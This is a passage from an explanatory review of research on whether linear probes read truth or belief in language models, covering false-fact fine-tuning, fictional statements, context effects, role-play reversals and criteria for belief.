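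$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ approximates how a change at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the decoded activations. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim, so the network seems to represent the conflict between the text and what it has learned.

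The original model rarely wrote as if the claims were true, so for this measurement it read text written by another model. That text might have made the words more likely, but readings from the prompt alone were similar.

Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned a copy of the model on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. When this copy was given a false fact it had not seen in training, words about falsity came up no more than for a true one. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It still mostly distinguished real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts, so the training had not erased its knowledge in general.

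The copy was less successful with events that happened after its training data ended, and more often named the prompt as its source for them. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because it had no prior knowledge of those events. Anna's cup is similar, because the model's only information about it comes from the text. Adding a character who believes a third version would turn this experiment into the test with Camille.

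*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also distinguishes correctness about the world from faithfulness to a supplied text, and notes that an answer based on a false text is acceptable only by the second standard. It tests whether probes trained on plain facts also work when a model answers questions from a passage or writes summaries. Good results on these tasks would show whether a probe tracks correctness or faithfulness only if the passages contradicted what the model has learned.

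### Statements that are neither true nor false

The two are harder to distinguish in famous fiction, because models learn it in training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* has a separate category for fictional truths, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A model can recall this without the story in its prompt.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared such statements with ones about things that don't exist even in fiction. Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Norminsk, which a program invented, is "located in Jamoates". The researchers count both kinds as neither true nor false. They collected activations from 16 open-weight models and trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others. Then they relabelled one kind of statement as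 true, trained the probe again on the same activations, and counted how many of its classifications changed:

| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Fiction | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Random activations | 3% | 4% | 7% |

(The paper's text gives 8.2% for fiction in word definitions, but its counts come to 9.0%.)

Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity makes a model's representation of truth more stable. But the activations never change, so the percentages measure how easily a probe's linear boundary can include the relabelled statements, not whether the model's representation changes. Fictional statements lie far from the others, so the boundary can move to place them on the true side with little effect on how the rest are classified. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 2.28 for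 fiction, 0.58 for invented names and 0.40 for false statements.

The result still matters for false-belief stories. Without the story, a statement about Anna's cup is more like one about Norminsk than one about Bikini Bottom, because the model could not have learned in training whether the cup statement or the Norminsk statement is true. The model represents such statements close to true and false ones, so a probe trained on ordinary facts may give them arbitrary readings. A story might prevent this by supplying the answer, but Dies and colleagues tested only isolated statements.

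### Following the text or the model's own judgement

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues put other statements before the one they tested. In one example, the model reads that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and then an answer to which month has the shortest days. They labelled each earlier statement "correct" or "incorrect". If the network accepts the labels, marking the statement about New York's location "incorrect" should weaken its support for the answer "December". If it relies on what it learned in training, the label should make no difference.

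The researchers tested several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. These are the average readings of one probe on Llama 2 7B, for answers that the earlier statements support. The probe's training texts did not include the earlier statements.

| Source of the statements | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.78 | 0.59 |
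| Descriptions of a picture the model can't see | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With school science, the reading largely followed the text, even though the model may well have known the statements were true. With the pictures, the text was the only source of information, yet calling the description incorrect slightly raised the reading. Schouten and colleagues suspect the probe picked up clues in the wording of the picture sentences. It may also have responded to how well two sentences fit together. For example, "The children are wet" fits with "Four children are playing in some water" whether or not that description is labelled correct.

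Irrelevant text also moved this probe's reading. In the science test, an unrelated statement moved it about 90% as far as a relevant one did, and a string of random characters moved it at least as far. Training the probe with the relevant statements present reduced both effects to between 50% and 60%.

Two further results are relevant to long conversations. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to the labels than the base version, so instruction tuning may make a network more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of supporting statements in Llama 2 13B towards the false end of the truth direction, the reading for the answer that followed from those statements fell by about ten percentage points. The reading for one claim can therefore affect the readings for later ones.

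### Why readings reversed for chakras but not for the aether

Lampinen and colleagues found that readings reversed after the chakra conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues found only small changes when models played Darwin and other historical figures. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

**Topic.** The chakra conversation contained the kind of claims that the questions later tested, whereas Darwin's prompt and training gave him little reason to mention the aether. Topic clearly matters within a conversation, since readings for general facts stayed stable while those for chakras reversed. It may also explain the difference between the two studies, which is a conjecture but has more support than the other explanations.

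A system prompt describes a role, whereas in a long conversation the assistant has already played it. But dialogue doesn't seem to be enough to reverse a probe's readings. When Sturgeon and colleagues put 32 questions and answers about a persona's life in the context, the average raw reading for that persona's mistaken beliefs fell by 0.50. Dialogue isn't always necessary either. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiment, the older probe usually scored false answers above true ones after a one-line instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther.

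Unlike Darwin, a flat-earther is defined by a false belief. Another conjecture, then, is that readings reverse when a prompt or conversation makes the false claim central to the role. This would fit the finding by Schouten and colleagues that earlier claims affect later readings, but nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the chakra reversal.

The results may differ because the statements appeared in different turns. Both reversals appeared in the assistant's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn. But they report that the turn makes no significant difference, which counts against this explanation. It remains a conjecture for the chakra conversation, where nobody has compared the two turns.

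**Probe training.** The chakra reversal also appeared without the opposite-day examples, so they did not cause it. Other training choices can matter a great deal, since von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that mostly preferred the true answers. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes on yes/no answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues used plain sentences outside any conversation. That difference may have contributed, but this is conjecture.

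The experiments also used different models, but model size is unlikely to explain the different results. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models changed more, yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed little.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. In one script, Darwin would argue for the aether over several exchanges, and in another of equal length he would talk about barnacles. After each script, researchers would apply both kinds of probe to the claim that the aether exists, placing the claim once in the user's turn and once as the assistant's answer. If the reading reversed only after the aether script, that would suggest the topic caused it. If it reversed only in the assistant's turn, that would suggest the cause was where the reading was taken. If the two probes disagreed about the same text, the cause would probably be a difference in how they were trained.

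### What would make a reading a belief

Even a reading that passed all these tests might not count as the model's belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for that, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means being right about questions where the model should have true beliefs. It is not enough, because other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, coincide with truth on those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes produced by an accuracy-based method. The probes' accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to 40–60% when the test included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

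**Coherence** requires the readings to be logically consistent, to work for combined statements, and to stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. If the direction reverses from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two methods.

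**Use** requires the network to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as beliefs guide action. Interventions can test this, but it is hard to say what effect a belief should have without knowing the model's goal, since true beliefs would also help a model that aimed to deceive.

These criteria do not automatically separate a model's beliefs from a character's. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true at world w" can satisfy coherence as well as "true" does, and the facts of a story are true at the story's world. Camille's beliefs can also be consistent. Interventions by Steele and colleagues indicate that the network uses a character's belief when it answers a question about her. To tell these candidates apart, the accuracy test has to include cases where the character's beliefs, the facts of the story and what the model learned in training all differ.

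The probe's direction fails the uniformity criterion for representing belief, because it reversed for only one topic, chakras. But Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation, since a model can learn from what it reads. If Camille's story included convincing news reports that Lyon was the capital, a model might reasonably represent Lyon as the capital in the real world too. The chakra script offered assertions but little evidence, so role-play is the more natural interpretation of that reversal.

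*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Accuracy was strong in large models, and coherence was moderate. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, and probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across domains. The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

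The uniformity result does not conflict with the chakra reversal. A direction can work equally well for geography and medicine when the model is not playing a role, and still reverse for one topic when the model plays a character who is wrong about it.
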